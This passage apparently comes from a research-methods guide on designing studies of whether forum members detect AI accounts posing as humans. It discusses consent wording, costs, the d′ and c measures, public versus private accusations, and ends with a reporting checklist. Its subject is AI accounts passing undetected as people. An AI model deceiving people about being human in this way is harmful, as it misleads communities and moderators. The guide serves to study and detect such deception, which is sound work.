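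People who know they are in a study may watch the other members more closely, or say less because they want to be helpful. Researchers can estimate part of this effect by varying the consent form. They could tell people in some rooms at the start that automated accounts may take part, and tell people in other rooms only that the study withholds details. The difference in ratings and accusations would show how much the warning matters, but not how people who have posted in a real community for years would treat a stranger. Recruiting an existing community, with its moderators' agreement, would come closer to those conditions, but researchers would probably find fewer groups to study.

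The design is also expensive. At half an hour a day, the 40 control accounts alone take 280 hours of paid writing. A cheaper study could show participants finished threads and ask for ratings and forced choices. It would measure d′ and c but not the voicing rate, because participants would make no unprompted accusations.

Private answers matter even though what people do unprompted decides whether an AI account gets away with it. The public accusation rate is the right measure for someone who only wants to know how often members will expose a bot under the present rules, but it can't predict what would happen under different rules. In the example, participants suspected the AI account much more often than the control account, so making reports easier could bring moderators useful information. If d′ were zero, the same change would only bring them more reports about people. Suspicion can also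 have effects without an accusation, for instance if readers discount an argument or stop replying.

The objection does apply to studies that report only a forced choice. People on a forum aren't told that exactly one of two members is an AI, and those who could identify the AI if told this may never think to look for one otherwise. A study also needs the unprompted measures to support a claim about everyday behavior.

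### Reporting checklist

- How many AI and human items there were, who or what produced them, and how the researchers know that the human ones contain no AI text.
- What participants knew about AI and its base rate at each stage, with the exact wording and order of the questions.
- Counts of every answer for AI and human items separately, including "not sure".
- d′ and c with intervals, the formulas used, and whether d′ refers to a single item or a pair.
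- Any correction for rates of 0 or 1, and a test for unequal spread if there are ratings.
- How the analysis allows for differences between judges, items and groups.
- Public accusations, private reports and private suspicions as separate figures, with the community's rules on accusing.
- For an undetectability claim, the smallest d′ that matters, chosen in advance, and the result of the equivalence test.
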